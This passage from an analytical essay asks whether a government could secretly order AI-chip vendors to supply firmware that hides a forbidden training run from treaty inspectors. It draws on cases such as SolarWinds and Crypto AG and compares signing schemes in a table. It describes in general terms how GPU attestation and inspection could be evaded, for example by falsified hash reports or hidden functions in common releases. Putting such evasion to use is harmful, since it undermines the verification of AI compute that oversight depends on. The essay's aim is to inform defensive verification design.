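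One part of Fleet Intelligence, its attestation check, does depend on the chip. Once a day or on demand, the service can request a signed report from a GPU and compare it with NVIDIA's reference values. NVIDIA says this works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs but not on Hopper. The service therefore has no signed evidence of which firmware an H100, which is a Hopper GPU, is running.

Even on newer chips, the check would not protect against a secret order to NVIDIA, because NVIDIA issues the reference values and runs the service that reports a pass. The agent's source code is public, but reading it would not reveal a deception in the firmware or in NVIDIA's cloud.

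Fleet Intelligence could also make an attack easier to plan. NVIDIA already collects internet addresses and GPU identities, and Fleet Intelligence adds near-real-time data on how busy the GPUs are and which driver they use. An American agency with access to these records could identify the chips in one building of a neocloud outside the United States, and the firmware the agency would have to imitate.

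### Getting the firmware signed and installed

Once a vendor has agreed, signing takes seconds, but writing firmware that works and hides its purpose takes longer. Apple estimated that it would need six to ten people to make iPhone software that removed a passcode limit. That is a reasonable first guess for a GPU too, although falsifying an attestation report could be much harder. A government with the key could use its own programmers and tell fewer people at the vendor, but it would also need the source code and, for encrypted firmware, the encryption key.

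Governments have obtained signatures without a vendor's help. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, used signing keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies. Flame, spyware that researchers found in 2012, carried a forged Microsoft signature that let it pose as a Windows update. Press reports attributed both to the United States and Israel. An agreement that bound only the vendor's management would not cover stolen keys or forged signatures.

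A government can easily install the firmware in its own country if the operator cooperates. A foreign operator might refuse a special update, particularly if it compares hashes with other customers, but the government could instead intercept the equipment in transit. An American intelligence document from 2010, which Snowden leaked, describes agents opening shipments of network equipment, adding hidden surveillance tools and sending the boxes on. To counter this, a treaty could require inspectors to check new and repaired boards before anyone plugs them in.

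A government could also put the hidden function in a release that everyone installs. Russian intelligence did this in 2020 after breaking into SolarWinds, an American company that makes network management software. About 18,000 customers installed an update with a valid signature and a hidden back door, but the intruders then went after only about 100 companies and nine American government agencies. The infected updates went undiscovered for nine months. SolarWinds was a victim, but a cooperating vendor could use the same method with a list of target GPUs.

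### Is there any evidence that it has happened?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public evidence that any government has ordered NVIDIA, Huawei or any other company to supply special firmware for an AI accelerator. Recipients would often be breaking the law if they revealed such an order, so the lack of public evidence is only a weak sign that none exists. The better governments have kept similar secrets about other products, the weaker that sign is.

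The longest-running case is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 and had it weaken the machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages. The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that the machines were rigged, but customers kept buying. Journalists did not establish who had owned the company until 2020. The agencies needed no court order, and laws about compelled signing would not have stopped them.

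A case from Juniper Networks is closer to chip firmware. In December 2015, Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls' operating system. One change, made in 2012, replaced a number in the random number generator, which probably let whoever chose the new number decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper shipped the altered software in its normal releases for about three years. Many cryptographers already suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening the generator's design, so an intruder may have taken over the agency's back door. The case supports NVIDIA's warning that built-in access attracts attackers.

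Britain spent years looking for a problem like this in Huawei's telecommunications equipment. From 2010, Huawei paid for a centre near Oxford where staff with British security clearance examined its code. The centre's oversight board reported serious engineering faults in 2019, but British security officials didn't believe the Chinese state had caused them. The centre also had trouble confirming that the source code it reviewed matched the software in British networks. After nearly a decade of privileged access, it hadn't found a state-ordered back door but couldn't rule one out.

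The British notice to Apple, by contrast, leaked within weeks. It affected a popular product, and Apple opposed it. If a vendor supported its government and the order covered only one data centre with an equally loyal operator, fewer people would have a reason to leak it. A rival state would be wise to assume that such an order could stay secret for the length of a treaty.

### One secret order under each scheme

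Bryan Ford, one of the designers of the CoSi signing protocol, argued during the Apple dispute in 2016 that a company should make itself unable to obey a government order in secret. If phones accepted only software that many independent witnesses had seen, a government could still order a special version but would have to do so in public. Joint signing goes further because the vendor could truthfully reply that its signature alone wouldn't be enough. Both arguments assume that the vendor wants an excuse to refuse and that the government will let it adopt the scheme.

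Suppose state A orders a chip vendor based there to help conceal a forbidden training run in one of A's data centres. The operator cooperates, and inspectors from state B query the chips often enough that the operator can't switch firmware between checks. A could ask the vendor for a special release whose real hash appears in the chips' reports. If the hardware permits, A could instead ask for a release that makes the chips report an approved hash. Or it could have the vendor hide a function in a release for all customers and activate it only in this data centre.

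The table assumes that the circuits work as documented. The rows with a boot ROM or fuses don't apply to accelerators already in use. If the data centre were in B, its operator could refuse either special release, but would probably install a common release containing the hidden function.

| Scheme | Special release, real hash reported | Special release, approved hash reported | Function hidden in a common release |
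|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor alone | Probably missed, because the vendor can list the hash as correct | Missed | Missed |
| Public log, checked by inspectors | Revealed if unlogged; open to analysis if logged | Missed if unlogged | Missed unless analysts find it |
| Public log, checked by boot ROM | Blocked if unlogged; open to analysis if logged | Blocked if unlogged; open to analysis if logged | Missed unless analysts find it |
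| Joint signing, checked by updatable firmware | Revealed, because B never approved the hash | Missed | Blocked if B's reviewers find it before signing |
| Joint signing, checked by boot ROM | Blocked if B's signature is required | Blocked if B's signature is required | Blocked if B's reviewers find it before signing |
| Frozen firmware, checked by inspectors | Revealed as a change | Missed | Missed if already present and overlooked; an order after the freeze comes too late |
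| Frozen firmware, hash fixed in fuses | Blocked | Blocked | Missed if already present and overlooked; an order after the freeze comes too late |
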